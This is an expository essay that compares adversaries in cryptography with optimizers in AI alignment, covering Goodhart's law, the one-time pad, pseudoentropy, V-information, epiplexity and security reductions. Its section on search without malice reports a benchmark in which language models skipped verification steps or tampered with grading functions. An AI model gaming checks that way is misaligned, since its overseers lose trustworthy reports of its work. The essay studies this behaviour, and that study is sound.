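# Computational and information-theoretic adversaries, and alignment concepts for bounded optimizers

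## What do an attacker in cryptography and an optimizer in alignment have in common?

Cryptography is the study of methods that keep information secret or intact when someone else is trying to read or change it. AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what their developers and users intend. The two fields have different histories and mostly different people, but researchers in both specify a property they want a system to have, then consider how a strong search might expose its weak points.

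Cryptographers have two standards of security. Information-theoretic security holds against an adversary with unlimited computing power. Computational security holds only against efficient adversaries, which finish in a feasible amount of time, and it usually rests on an unproved assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. Alignment researchers have no settled counterpart to these standards. It is unclear whether a good definition of honesty in an AI system, for example, has to hold under any amount of optimization or only some stated amount.

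### Security as a game

"Secure" is too vague to prove anything about, so cryptographers define it with a game. A challenger secretly sets up one of two situations, and an adversary sees some output and answers yes or no. Any procedure that might make the definition fail counts as an adversary, even a short program with no motive. Boneh and Shoup (2017), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, define the adversary's advantage as the difference between its probabilities of answering yes in the two situations. An adversary that always answers yes has advantage 0, and one that always tells the situations apart has advantage 1.

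A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that should look random. Wu's *Cryptographic Definitions*, written for students at the University of Texas at Austin, sets out the standard game, in which a challenger sends an adversary either the generator's output or a truly random string of the same length. For example, a toy generator could turn two random bits into three by appending a 1 if the two bits differ and a 0 if they match. Its only outputs are 000, 011, 101 and 110. Suppose the adversary answers "yes, this came from the generator" whenever it receives one of these strings. It says yes every time the generator made the string, but only half the time when the string is random, because four of the eight possible strings are on the list. Its advantage, the difference between these two probabilities, is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, which is far too large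 for the generator to be secure.

The same adversary can also play a guessing version, in which the challenger picks the situation by a coin flip and the adversary guesses which one was picked. The adversary is right with probability 3/4, which is 1/4 better than a blind guess. Boneh and Shoup show that the advantage is always twice this difference.

A real generator might use a seed of 128 bits. The attack on the toy generator still works in principle, by listing every output the generator can produce and checking whether the string is there. But the list would have up to 2¹²⁸ entries, too many to ever write out. Should a definition of security count an attack like that?

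### Time limits and negligible chances

In 1955, the mathematician John Nash argued in letters to the US National Security Agency that a cipher could be secure in practice even if the enemy could break it in principle, provided the computation took long enough. Rosulek's *Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations* quotes these letters and estimates what such long computations would cost. At Amazon's 2018 cloud rates, 2⁵⁰ processor cycles cost about $3.50, 2⁷⁵ cost about $130 million, and 2⁹² cost about $20 trillion, roughly the GDP of the United States at the time. Trying that many keys would cost more, because testing each one takes many cycles.

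A security parameter is a number that the defender raises to make attacks require more computation. It is usually the key length, n, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key. The defender picks the parameter and the adversary knows it, according to the University of Edinburgh's lecture slides *Computational Secrecy*.

An efficient adversary runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than nᶜ for some fixed c. If n doubles, n³ grows eightfold, while 2ⁿ is squared. The definition is crude, since a procedure that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient even though nobody could run it. Cryptographers accept this because a polynomial-time attack repeated a polynomial number of times is still polynomial, which keeps proofs manageable. They can instead state explicit limits, saying that no adversary that runs for t steps gets an advantage above ε. The Edinburgh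 slides acknowledge that t and ε are what people care about in practice, but the numbers depend on the exact model of the computer and the theory gets messy.

A time limit alone is not enough, because a single blind guess at a key is very cheap and occasionally right. So the definitions tolerate a negligible chance of success, one that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in n. Rosulek's example is a game of guessing random strings. In one situation, a program draws a fresh n-bit string for each guess and reports truthfully whether the guess was correct. In the other, it always reports "wrong". The adversary can tell the difference only by hitting a string, so q guesses give it an advantage of at most q/2ⁿ. Suppose it makes n² guesses:

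| Key length n | Guesses n² | Largest possible advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | about 10% |
| 20 | 400 | about 0.04% |
| 40 | 1,600 | about 1.5 in a billion |

With each row, the adversary does more work but its chance of success shrinks. A chance of 1/n⁵ also shrinks towards zero as n grows, but it is not negligible, because an efficient adversary could repeat the attack a small multiple of n⁵ times and would probably succeed.

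A scheme is computationally secure if every efficient adversary has a negligible advantage. The hard part is proving this for every such adversary. For the guessing game, Rosulek can prove the bound for all adversaries directly. For most practical ciphers, cryptographers need a reduction, a procedure that turns any successful attack into a solution to a problem they assume to be hard.

### Mutual information

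Secrecy against an adversary with no time limit needs a measure that doesn't depend on computation, such as mutual information. Mutual information is how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another, usually in bits. If two fair coins are tossed separately, seeing the second doesn't reduce uncertainty about the first, so the mutual information is 0. If someone instead places the second coin to match the first, seeing it removes all the uncertainty, which for a fair coin is 1 bit. If the second coin matches only 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

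A value of zero means that the two variables are independent, so no calculation on one of them, however long, reveals anything about the other.

This is a fact about the underlying probabilities, which a small sample can misrepresent. A commenter on *Why Agent Foundations?*, an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, pointed out that two independent fair coins, tossed three times each, might both come up heads, heads, tails. The mutual information computed from those tosses alone is about 0.92 bits, but the true value is 0. An engineer can therefore design for zero mutual information, or prove it from a description of the system, but cannot confirm it with any finite set of measurements.

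### Optimizers and proxies

An optimizer is a process that searches among options for those that score high on some target. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter definition, which requires that the system run the search internally and explicitly represent the target. Training a neural network qualifies, since it searches through settings of the network's parameters, and so does a program that compares plans. The person who designs a bottle cap is also an optimizer, but the cap is not, because it keeps water in without searching for anything. A trained network may or may not be an optimizer itself, depending on what it computes internally.

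The target is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what someone wants. In a story Wentworth retells, Soviet planners rewarded a nail factory for the number of nails it made, so it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When they switched to total weight, it made big lumps of steel. This illustrates Goodhart's law, which says that a proxy may stop tracking the goal once somebody optimizes it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) quotes him and lists four mechanisms behind the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Only the adversarial mechanism needs an opponent; picking basketball players by height alone is enough to produce the regressional one.

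Goodhart's law has exceptions that matter for any comparison with cryptography. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the proxy as the goal plus an error. They study the average value of the goal among options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold m, as m rises without limit. If the goal and the error follow independent bell curves, with standard deviations of 2 and 1 respectively, their formula puts this average at about 0.8m. The proxy overstates the goal, but selecting for higher proxy scores still increases the goal.

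The result reverses when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but far more common than very large values of the goal. An extreme score then almost always comes from an extreme error. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, large errors also tend to come with small values of the goal. For one choice of parameters, the average goal falls as 1/m², so raising the threshold tenfold cuts it to a hundredth. Which outcome occurs depends on how the rare, extreme cases behave, and ordinary testing hardly ever samples them.

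### Search without malice

Cryptographers know that an attacker can find failures that random testing would miss. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment, illustrates this with a program that accepts one kilobyte of input and so has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them made it misbehave, the program could run on a billion random inputs per second until the end of the universe without hitting a bad one. An attacker who understands the program may find one in an afternoon. The security expert in the dialogue says, "What matters isn't so much the “adversary” part as the optimization part."

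Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* makes the same point without an attacker. A number drawn from a standard bell curve exceeds 4 about three times in 100,000. (Garrabrant's figure is 0.006%, which counts both tails.) The largest of a million draws almost certainly exceeds 4. In a second example, a tiny error in the target has little effect on a weak search but reverses the result of a strong one. If we draw ten random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from a target of 0.499, it will lie near 0 or 1, and changing the target to 0.501 makes almost no difference. With a vast number of draws, the same change almost certainly moves the winner from close to 1 to close to 0.

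A search for high scores also finds cases where a definition differs from the intention behind it, if those cases score well, so it tests the definition much as an attacker would. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, an essay arguing that alignment needs the habits of security work, gives an example from biology. Michael Wade repeatedly selected insect populations for low numbers of adults. In some populations, the insects ate more of their own eggs and larvae rather than breeding less, as one might have hoped.

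AI systems now provide examples too. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave 13 language models multi-step tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the functions that grade the work. The models, since superseded, took shortcuts in between 0% and 13.9% of cases. In one comparison, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding high-scoring behavior, was associated with a rise from 0.6% to 13.9%. In 72% of the episodes with exploits, the model's written reasoning gave an explicit rationale, which suggests that it often treated the exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem. Simple changes to the test environment removed most of the exploits. But some models that almost never used exploits on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, where an honest solution was more difficult to find.

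A skeptic can still ask why a system that nobody built to be hostile would exert hostile pressure. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *AI safety mindset* partly agrees, saying that the aim is to configure the AI so that it never becomes an adversary, and that the work resembles cryptography in the strain it puts on the designer. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* argues that the pressure comes from learning itself. If a safety argument rests on a false assumption, a system good at finding out what is true may discover that the assumption is false, and the developers would then prefer a weaker system. A commenter objected that a system might know this and do nothing about it. That seems right, since the knowledge creates pressure only when using it raises the system's score.

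The attacker and the optimizer differ most in what they look for. An attacker is trying to cause a failure, and any failure will do, while an optimizer runs into only the failures that improve its score. A definition might therefore hold up under heavy optimization and still fail against someone trying to break it.

Cryptographers handle such differences by writing them into the definition. The course page *Formal Models for Cryptography* lists three questions for any security model: what access the adversary has to the system, how much power it has, and what its goal is. In the generator game, the adversary sees one string, runs in polynomial time, and tries to tell generated strings from random ones.

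Definitions in alignment seldom go into this detail. Wentworth wants True Names, his term for formulations that keep working under "lots of optimization pressure", but he does not specify how much. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained optimizer robustly aligned if its objective agrees with the training objective across distributions, meaning the different kinds of situation it might meet. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and a maze with blue doors would show which. But an agent could pass a thousand random mazes and fail in one that a search through a billion would find, and the definition does not settle whether that agent is robustly aligned.

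## What can be hidden from an unlimited adversary, and what only from an efficient one?

In encryption, a sender uses a key to turn a message into a ciphertext, and a receiver with the same key turns it back. An eavesdropper sees the ciphertext but doesn't have the key. Hiding everything about the message from an unlimited eavesdropper requires a key at least as long as the message. Against an efficient eavesdropper, a 128-bit key seems to be enough for a message of any practical length.

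### The one-time pad

An eavesdropper may think some messages more likely than others before seeing any ciphertext. Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), called a cipher perfectly secret if seeing the ciphertext never changes these probabilities. Kalai's *Lecture 1*, from a cryptography course at MIT, proves that a cipher is perfectly secret exactly when any two messages have the same probability of producing any given ciphertext, a condition that depends only on the cipher. The mutual information between message and ciphertext is then zero.

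The one-time pad meets this condition. The message is n bits long, and the key is n random bits. Each bit of the ciphertext is 1 if the message bit and the key bit differ, and 0 if they match. This operation is called XOR and written ⊕. Encrypting 0110 with the key 1100 gives 1010, and applying the key again gives back 0110.

The pad is perfectly secret because, for any n-bit message m and ciphertext c, exactly one key turns m into c, namely m ⊕ c. The sender uses that key with probability 1/2ⁿ, so every message produces c with the same probability. An eavesdropper who sees 1010 can try all 16 keys, but this yields all 16 four-bit messages, and the ciphertext gives no reason to prefer one of them. The proof assumes no limit on computing time, so it holds against an unlimited adversary.

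The one-time pad requires a fresh key for every message. If a sender uses the same key twice, XORing the two ciphertexts cancels the key and leaves m₁ ⊕ m₂, which can be enough to work out both messages when they are in ordinary language. The Soviet Union reused keys in the 1940s because producing enough of them was laborious. *Cryptography*, a chapter of Boaz Barak's online textbook on theoretical computer science, recounts how the US Army's Venona project noticed the reuse in 1943 and eventually exposed hundreds of agents.

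### Why short keys fail

Shannon proved that a perfectly secret cipher needs at least as many keys as there are possible messages. Suppose a cipher has fewer. An unlimited adversary can intercept a ciphertext and decrypt it with every key. Each key gives one message, so at least one possible message never appears. The adversary can rule that message out, which changes its probability to zero, so the cipher is not perfectly secret.

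Reyzin (2019), in *Lecture Notes on Perfect Secrecy*, describes an attack that works when some messages can produce a ciphertext c and others cannot. The adversary picks one message of each kind and answers "yes" whenever it sees c. Its advantage is above zero, though it may be tiny.

With a long enough message, the adversary can usually rule out far more than one possibility. Shannon worked through a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter of the message by the same number of places and so has only 26 keys. He opened a book at random and encrypted a passage starting with the letters "creas", from the middle of "increases". With one letter intercepted, the correct decryption had a probability of 2.8%, the frequency of C in English. The probability rose to 3.8% with two letters, 11% with three and 37% with four, when the only other candidate was "pern". With five letters, no other candidate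 was left.

Barak gives a general bound for an n-bit key and a longer, L-bit message. The adversary fixes one message, x₀, and answers "yes" if any key could have turned x₀ into the ciphertext it sees. When the message is x₀, it always says yes. But x₀ has at most 2ⁿ possible ciphertexts, one for each key. Under any given key, different messages have different ciphertexts, so at most 2ⁿ of the 2ᴸ messages encrypt to one of these. Averaging over the messages shows that for at least one of them, x₁, the adversary says yes with probability at most 2ⁿ⁻ᴸ. Its advantage in telling x₀ from x₁ is therefore at least 1 − 2ⁿ⁻ᴸ. This bound is 1/2 when the key is one bit shorter than the message, and more than 0.999 when it is ten bits shorter.

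The toy generator that turns two bits into three always produces an output with an even number of 1s. If a sender uses that output as the pad for a three-bit message, the ciphertext reveals whether the message has an even or odd number of 1s.

### Small leaks

Perfect secrecy requires the adversary's advantage to be exactly zero. Statistical security still allows the adversary unlimited computation but permits a small advantage. This relaxation barely shortens the required key, by Barak's bound, but is useful for describing systems with slight imperfections.

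Suppose the device that makes a one-time pad is slightly faulty, so that each key bit is 0 with probability 0.501. Each ciphertext bit then matches the message bit 50.1% of the time. If the message bit is a fair coin toss, the ciphertext bit leaks about 0.000002 nats of information about it. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.)

Pinsker's inequality turns such a leak into a limit on the adversary. If a message and its ciphertext share I nats of mutual information, no test can have an advantage above √(I/2) in distinguishing the real pair from a message with an unrelated ciphertext. One such test checks whether the adversary's guess, based on the ciphertext, equals the message. An unrelated ciphertext can't make the guess better than a blind one, so with the real ciphertext the adversary beats the best blind guess by at most √(I/2). For 0.000002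 nats this limit is 0.001. The adversary reaches it against the faulty pad by guessing that the message bit equals the ciphertext bit, which is right with probability 0.501.

Because of the square root, a leak of only two millionths of a nat can give an edge of one in a thousand. Leaks also add up. Suppose the sender encrypts the same secret bit a million times with fresh bits from the faulty device. Given the secret, the ciphertext bits are independent of one another, so the total leak is at most the sum of the separate leaks, or 2 nats. Pinsker's limit is then √(2/2) = 1, which does not restrict the adversary's edge at all.

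One fair bit can't leak 2 nats, because it holds only about 0.69. A longer secret can, for example if each of the million leaks concerns a different bit of it. Even so, the adversary can recover the single bit about 97.7% of the time by majority vote, because the expected number of ciphertext bits that match the secret is 501,000, with a standard deviation of 500.

If the leaks are not independent given the secret, the total leak can exceed even the sum of the individual leaks. For example, when a sender encrypts two messages with the same one-time pad, each ciphertext on its own has zero mutual information with the messages, but the two together reveal m₁ ⊕ m₂. An engineer who checked each output separately would miss this leak.

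Cryptographers relax perfect secrecy using statistical distance as well as mutual information. Statistical distance is the largest advantage that any test can have, however long it runs. *Security Formalizations and Their Relationships for Encryption and Key Agreement* (2014) studies the gaps between definitions of both kinds. All these definitions assume an adversary with unlimited computing power, so none of them allows a short key.

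### Secrecy against efficient adversaries

People use ciphers with 128-bit keys to protect terabytes of data. An unlimited adversary could break these ciphers almost every time by trying every key, so their secrecy can only be computational.

Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, set the goal that an adversary who knows the encryption method and sees the ciphertext should learn nothing about the message. The standard way to make this precise is computational indistinguishability, which requires that, for any two messages of the same length, no efficient adversary has more than a negligible advantage in telling their encryptions apart.

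Comparing two messages tests for every fact about a message that an adversary might want. For example, if an efficient procedure could tell from the ciphertext whether a message mentions money, it could distinguish an encryption of a message that does from an encryption of one that doesn't, and the cipher would fail the definition.

Goldwasser and Micali also defined semantic security, which requires that seeing the ciphertext only slightly improve an efficient adversary's ability to work out anything about the message. Sloan (1986), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, compared their two definitions with a third, by Andrew Yao, and the three turned out to be equivalent. Because the definitions have different starting points, their equivalence is some evidence that they capture what people mean by secrecy.

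The definition would be perfect secrecy if it covered every adversary and required an advantage of exactly zero. The two standards therefore differ only in which adversaries they cover and how much advantage they allow.

For a pseudorandom generator, the same standard means that no efficient adversary can tell its output from random bits. Yao showed in 1982 that this is equivalent to requiring that no efficient adversary who sees the first part of the output can guess the next bit noticeably better than by tossing a coin. The toy generator fails this test because its first two bits determine the third.

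A secure generator removes the need for long keys. In a stream cipher, two people share a short key, stretch it with the generator into a mask as long as the message, and use the mask like a one-time pad.

### A 128-bit key and a million-bit message

Let the key K be 128 random bits, and let a generator G stretch it into a mask of a million bits. The message M is also a million bits long, with every possible string equally likely. The ciphertext is C = M ⊕ G(K).

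Before seeing the ciphertext, an adversary has a million bits of uncertainty about the message. Afterwards, the message must be C ⊕ G(K) for one of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys, all equally likely. If different keys always give different masks, this leaves 2¹²⁸ equally likely messages, or 128 bits of uncertainty. The mutual information between message and ciphertext is therefore 1,000,000 − 128 = 999,872 bits. (If some keys shared a mask, fewer candidates would remain, and the figure would be slightly higher.)

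By this measure, the ciphertext reveals more than 99.98% of the message. Even so, an unlimited adversary cannot tell which of the 2¹²⁸ candidates is correct, because the message is random. If it were in English, the adversary could rule out nearly all the wrong keys because they would produce gibberish. Shannon estimated the amount of ciphertext needed to determine a unique solution by dividing the uncertainty of the key by the redundancy of each letter. He put the redundancy of English at about 0.7 decimal digits per letter, or 2.3 bits. For a 128-bit key, the estimate is about 55 letters.

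An adversary would still have to find the right key among about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A machine that tested a billion billion keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all, nearly 800 times the age of the universe.

An efficient adversary could break the cipher only by exploiting a flaw in the generator. Barak shows that any efficient adversary that tells encryptions of two messages apart with advantage a can be turned into an efficient procedure that tells the generator's masks from random strings with advantage at least a/2. If the generator is secure, which is unproved, the 999,872 bits are of no practical use to the efficient adversary. The assumption can't be avoided, because if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve (P = NP), an efficient adversary could break any cipher whose messages are noticeably longer than its key.

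Zero mutual information is thus enough for secrecy, but it is stricter than necessary against an efficient adversary. Allowing a small leak wouldn't help, because no sensible threshold would allow 999,872 bits out of a million. Mutual information, which Wentworth gives as an example of a True Name, doesn't distinguish this cipher from one that really does reveal nearly everything.

### Pseudoentropy and usable information

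Several measures of information account for the observer's limits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares some of them with a new measure it introduces.

In the best-known version of pseudoentropy, which cryptographers call HILL after its four inventors' initials, a source has k bits if no efficient test can distinguish it from some source with k bits of entropy. The million-bit mask has only 128 bits of entropy, because the key determines it. But no efficient test can distinguish it from a million random bits, so it has a million bits of pseudoentropy. Yao's version uses compression instead. Someone who knows the key can describe the mask in 128 bits, but nobody can efficiently compress it that far without the key.

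Pseudoentropy describes how random something looks. For how much one thing reveals about another, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed V-information. The letter V stands for a chosen family of predictors, which are the only methods that the observer can use. A predictor takes an observation X and assigns a probability to each possible value of Y. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the value that occurred. The V-entropy H_V(Y | X) is the lowest loss that the family can reach when it sees X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X. The V-information from X to Y is the difference:

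I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The family V must allow a predictor to ignore X, so that seeing X never makes predictions worse. If V contains all possible predictors, V-information equals mutual information.

For example, let X be two fair coin tosses and let Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The mutual information is 1 bit, because X determines Y. If V contains only predictors that use one of the two values in X, the V-information is zero, because each toss alone is independent of Y. Replacing one toss with the XOR of both raises the V-information to 1 bit, because the XOR equals Y and a predictor in V can use it.

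Processing X can increase its V-information about Y, even though the data processing inequality rules out any increase in their mutual information. Xu and colleagues argue that this is an advantage when the observer has limits. For example, decrypting a message creates no mutual information but makes the message much more useful to a reader. V-information also depends on direction. If a function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, its input provides a lot of V-information about its output, but the output provides little about the input.

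Machine learning researchers use the measure to study neural networks. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a network's internal representation can have high mutual information with a label but be of little use to the component that reads it, if the representation encodes the label in a complicated way.

V-information also limits how well an adversary in V can guess a secret. Suppose a member of V guesses a secret fair bit correctly with probability 1/2 + d. If V also contains a predictor that assigns probability 1/2 + d to the same guess, the V-information is at least 2d² nats. So d is at most the square root of half the V-information. This is the same limit as Pinsker's, but it applies only to adversaries in V.

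For simple families of predictors, researchers can estimate V-information from samples with a guaranteed accuracy. Xu and colleagues give a formula for linear predictors with bounded weights. If the inputs and outputs are vectors of length at most 1, a million samples give an error below 0.04 nats with 98% confidence, which is enough to detect a large leak. By the same formula, confirming that a leak is as small as the faulty pad's 0.000002 nats would take about 370 trillion samples, although the formula gives a worst-case guarantee and the actual error may be smaller.

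Choosing the family is difficult. A cryptographic definition covers every efficient procedure, but an experimenter measures V-information with only linear predictors or one type of neural network. A result near zero therefore does not rule out a leak to some other method, just as the predictors that use only one coin miss the XOR completely.

Including every fast predictor causes the opposite problem. Finzi and colleagues object that V-information limits how long a predictor runs but not how long it takes to find one. Suppose a company encrypts all its messages with one fixed key. The family of fast predictors includes a decryption program with that key written into it, so the V-information is high even though no outsider could feasibly find that program. (The million-bit example avoids this because the key is part of the random draw, and no single program contains the right key every time.)

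### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues instead asked how much a model can learn from data. A measure of unpredictability can't answer this, because random noise is hard to predict but contains nothing to learn. They therefore split the information in data into a random part and a structural part, and call the structural part epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity.

Their definition starts with all programs that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T. Describing the data with the help of a program P takes |P| bits for the program itself, plus an average of log₂(1/P(X)) bits for whatever it fails to predict. Let P* be the program with the smallest total. Epiplexity is the length of P*, and time-bounded entropy is the number of bits that P* leaves unexplained:

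S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

A million random bits have a time-bounded entropy of about a million and almost no epiplexity, since a very short program can assign equal probability to every string. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. Data have high epiplexity when a long program improves predictions enough to save more bits than its extra length adds.

Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure generator looks like almost pure noise to an efficient observer. If the output has n bits and ε is the largest advantage of any efficient adversary, the time-bounded entropy is more than n − 2 − nε, while epiplexity is at most a constant plus nε. The theorem concerns keys of growing length, but it gives a rough estimate for the million-bit mask. If ε were one in a billion, the time-bounded entropy would be at most about 2 bits short of a million.

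They also prove that running the generator creates time-bounded entropy. The generator expands a 128-bit key into a mask that looks to the observer like a million random bits, an increase of roughly 999,872 bits, even though it adds no randomness. The ciphertext and the message also share roughly 999,872 bits of mutual information, because this is also the difference between how random the mask looks and how random it is.

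The objection to V-information also partly applies to the formal definition. If the key is fixed, a program with the key written into it is only 128 bits longer, and the definition doesn't count the time needed to find that program. In practice, Finzi and colleagues search only among neural networks and count the training time against the limit T, which excludes programs that nobody could find.

The simplest estimate of epiplexity is the area between a network's loss curve during training and its final loss. The area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls almost at once. It is large when the network keeps improving for a long time. This estimate is not rigorous. A more careful method takes 2 to 10 times as long and usually gives values several times smaller, but the two methods rank datasets in mostly the same order.

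One test of the idea used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and change according to a fixed rule about their neighbors. Language models were trained to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, using three rules that are about equally short to write down. With rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict the row. With rule 30, they made no progress, so the data had entropy but no epiplexity. With rule 54, they improved slowly throughout training, and epiplexity was high.

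In another experiment, the researchers ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid some of the starting bits from the model. The computation the model needed to reach the best possible predictions grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits, as one would expect if it had learned to try every combination, as in a search for a key.

In real data, with a compute budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images counted as random. The researchers suggest that text's high epiplexity helps explain why training on it carries over to so many other tasks, though they stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular task.

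Later work has also treated epiplexity as a measure of learning. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) uses it to judge whether a model can keep learning from data it generates itself, which must be neither too simple nor too hard for the model. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that existing estimates of epiplexity do not readily provide a signal that takes little enough computation to guide training directly.

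For secrecy, time-bounded entropy is more relevant than epiplexity, because low epiplexity can mean either that the data are trivial or that they are completely opaque. Any estimate of time-bounded entropy also depends on the budget and on the networks that researchers tried. In a further test with rule 54, they compared a network that predicted the final row directly with one that could work through the intermediate steps. At low budgets, the direct network did better and learned a growing collection of approximate patterns. Past a certain budget, the step-by-step network overtook it, probably by learning the short rule itself, and the total bits needed to describe the data dropped abruptly. A measurement just below that budget would not have shown that the drop was coming.

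## What does a proof by reduction establish?

The secrecy of a stream cipher depends on its generator, and nobody has proved that any generator is secure. Cryptographers can use a reduction to prove the weaker claim that breaking the cipher is about as hard as breaking the generator.

### From the cipher to the generator

Suppose an adversary A can tell encryptions of two messages apart with advantage d. If a coin flip decides which message the sender encrypts, A guesses the right one with probability 1/2 + d/2. The reduction uses A to build a second adversary, B, which receives a string r and has to say whether r came from the generator or is truly random. B works like this:

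1. Get two messages of the same length, m₀ and m₁, from A.
2. Flip a coin to choose one of them, m_b.
3. Compute r ⊕ m_b and give it to A as the ciphertext.
4. Let A guess which message it is.
5. Answer "yes, r came from the generator" if A guessed right, and "no" if it guessed wrong.

If r came from the generator, A receives a real encryption and guesses correctly with probability 1/2 + d/2. If r is random, step 3 is a one-time pad, so the ciphertext contains no information about the coin flip and A guesses correctly with probability exactly 1/2, however powerful it is. B's advantage is the difference between its probabilities of answering yes in the two cases, which is d/2. B takes about as long to run as A.

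For example, take the toy generator that turns two bits into three. Let A submit the messages 000 and 001, then guess 000 if the ciphertext has an even number of 1s and 001 otherwise. Since the generator's outputs all have an even number of 1s, A is always right, and d = 1. B then answers yes exactly when r has an even number of 1s. This is the earlier attack on the toy generator, with the same advantage of 1/2, although counting 1s is not one of B's five steps.

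Because B only uses A's answers, the argument covers every efficient A, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. But it shows only that the generator is secure if the assumption is true. As Naor put it in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), such a proof shows that either the system is secure or the assumption is false.

The implication also covers only the game in the definition, where the adversary reads one ciphertext per key. An attacker who can alter ciphertexts doesn't need to break the generator. Flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted message, so someone who knows where the amount appears in a payment order can change it without the key. Reusing a key is as harmful as it is with the one-time pad. Microsoft made this mistake in its original Windows NT software for private network connections, which encrypted both directions of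 a conversation with the same key.

Cryptographers disagree about how much confidence such proofs should give. The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes started the argument with *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004), which held that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics has limited relevance to security and often misleads people. The computer scientist Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that cryptography needs rigorous proof more than any other discipline, because an adversary will look for exactly the situations the designer didn't expect, where intuition is least reliable.

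### Many messages

Real systems encrypt more than one message. Suppose a system encrypts 2³⁰ messages, about a billion, each with a fresh key, and no feasible adversary has an advantage above 2⁻⁸⁰ against any single encryption. How large an advantage could a feasible adversary have if it saw all the ciphertexts and had to tell which of two lists of messages they encrypt?

Cryptographers answer this with a hybrid argument. They consider a series of situations in which the first i ciphertexts encrypt messages from the second list and the rest encrypt messages from the first. As i goes from 0 to 2³⁰, the second list replaces the first, one ciphertext at a time. The adversary's probability of answering yes changes by its whole advantage, D, over these steps, so at least one step must change it by D/2³⁰ or more.

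The situations before and after that step differ in a single ciphertext. An adversary that tells them apart can be used to attack a single encryption, because the attacker can make all the other ciphertexts with its own keys. So D/2³⁰ is at most 2⁻⁸⁰, and D is at most 2⁻⁵⁰.

An advantage of 2⁻⁵⁰ is less than one in a quadrillion, which is harmless. But a per-message limit of 2⁻⁴⁰ would only guarantee an overall advantage of at most about one in a thousand, and a per-message limit of 2⁻³⁰ would guarantee nothing.

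This loss sometimes reflects a real attack rather than an artifact of the proof. Suppose all the messages start with the same long, publicly known header. An eavesdropper can XOR the header out of each ciphertext to get the beginning of each mask. Then it tries keys one at a time, checking the beginning of each resulting mask against a table of all 2³⁰. It should find somebody's key after about 2⁹⁸ trials, whereas finding one particular 128-bit key takes about 2¹²⁷ on average. A later review, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* by Koblitz and Menezes (2019), describes attacks on published encryption and message authentication schemes that likewise run n times faster against n users than the best known attacks against one.

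### Loose reductions

A reduction turns an attack that takes time T and succeeds with probability ε into an algorithm for the hard problem that takes time T′ and succeeds with probability ε′. The tightness gap, T′ε/(Tε′), is the factor by which the ratio of time to success probability increases. For the stream cipher it is about 2, which hardly matters, but many published reductions have far larger gaps.

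Suppose the hard problem takes 2⁸⁰ steps to solve and the gap is 2⁴⁰. The proof then rules out only attacks that take fewer than 2⁴⁰ steps. If each step took a thousand processor cycles, an attack of 2⁴⁰ steps would cost about $3.50 at the 2018 cloud prices that Rosulek used. There may be no such attack, but the proof doesn't rule it out. A designer can compensate by choosing a problem that takes 2¹²⁰ steps, which makes the scheme slower. Koblitz and Menezes complain that standards bodies generally ignore the gap when they recommend key sizes.

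One example from Koblitz and Menezes is the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, which repeatedly squares a number modulo a product of two primes and outputs a few bits each time. A theorem about very large numbers suggested that 9 bits per squaring would be safe with a 768-bit modulus. When Koblitz and Menezes put those figures into the explicit bounds behind such theorems, one bound guaranteed security only against adversaries whose running time was less than a negative number. They also cite a gap of 2⁵⁰⁴ at realistic sizes for a theorem that supports much of lattice cryptography, a leading approach to resisting quantum computers.

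Goldreich replies that polynomial time is a convenient convention and that the theory can be done with explicit limits on time and advantage. He blames the trouble on people who mistake the convention for the theory. This is a fair defense of the theory, and the arithmetic above uses such explicit limits, but his reply doesn't help an engineer who chose a key size based on a theorem without explicit bounds.

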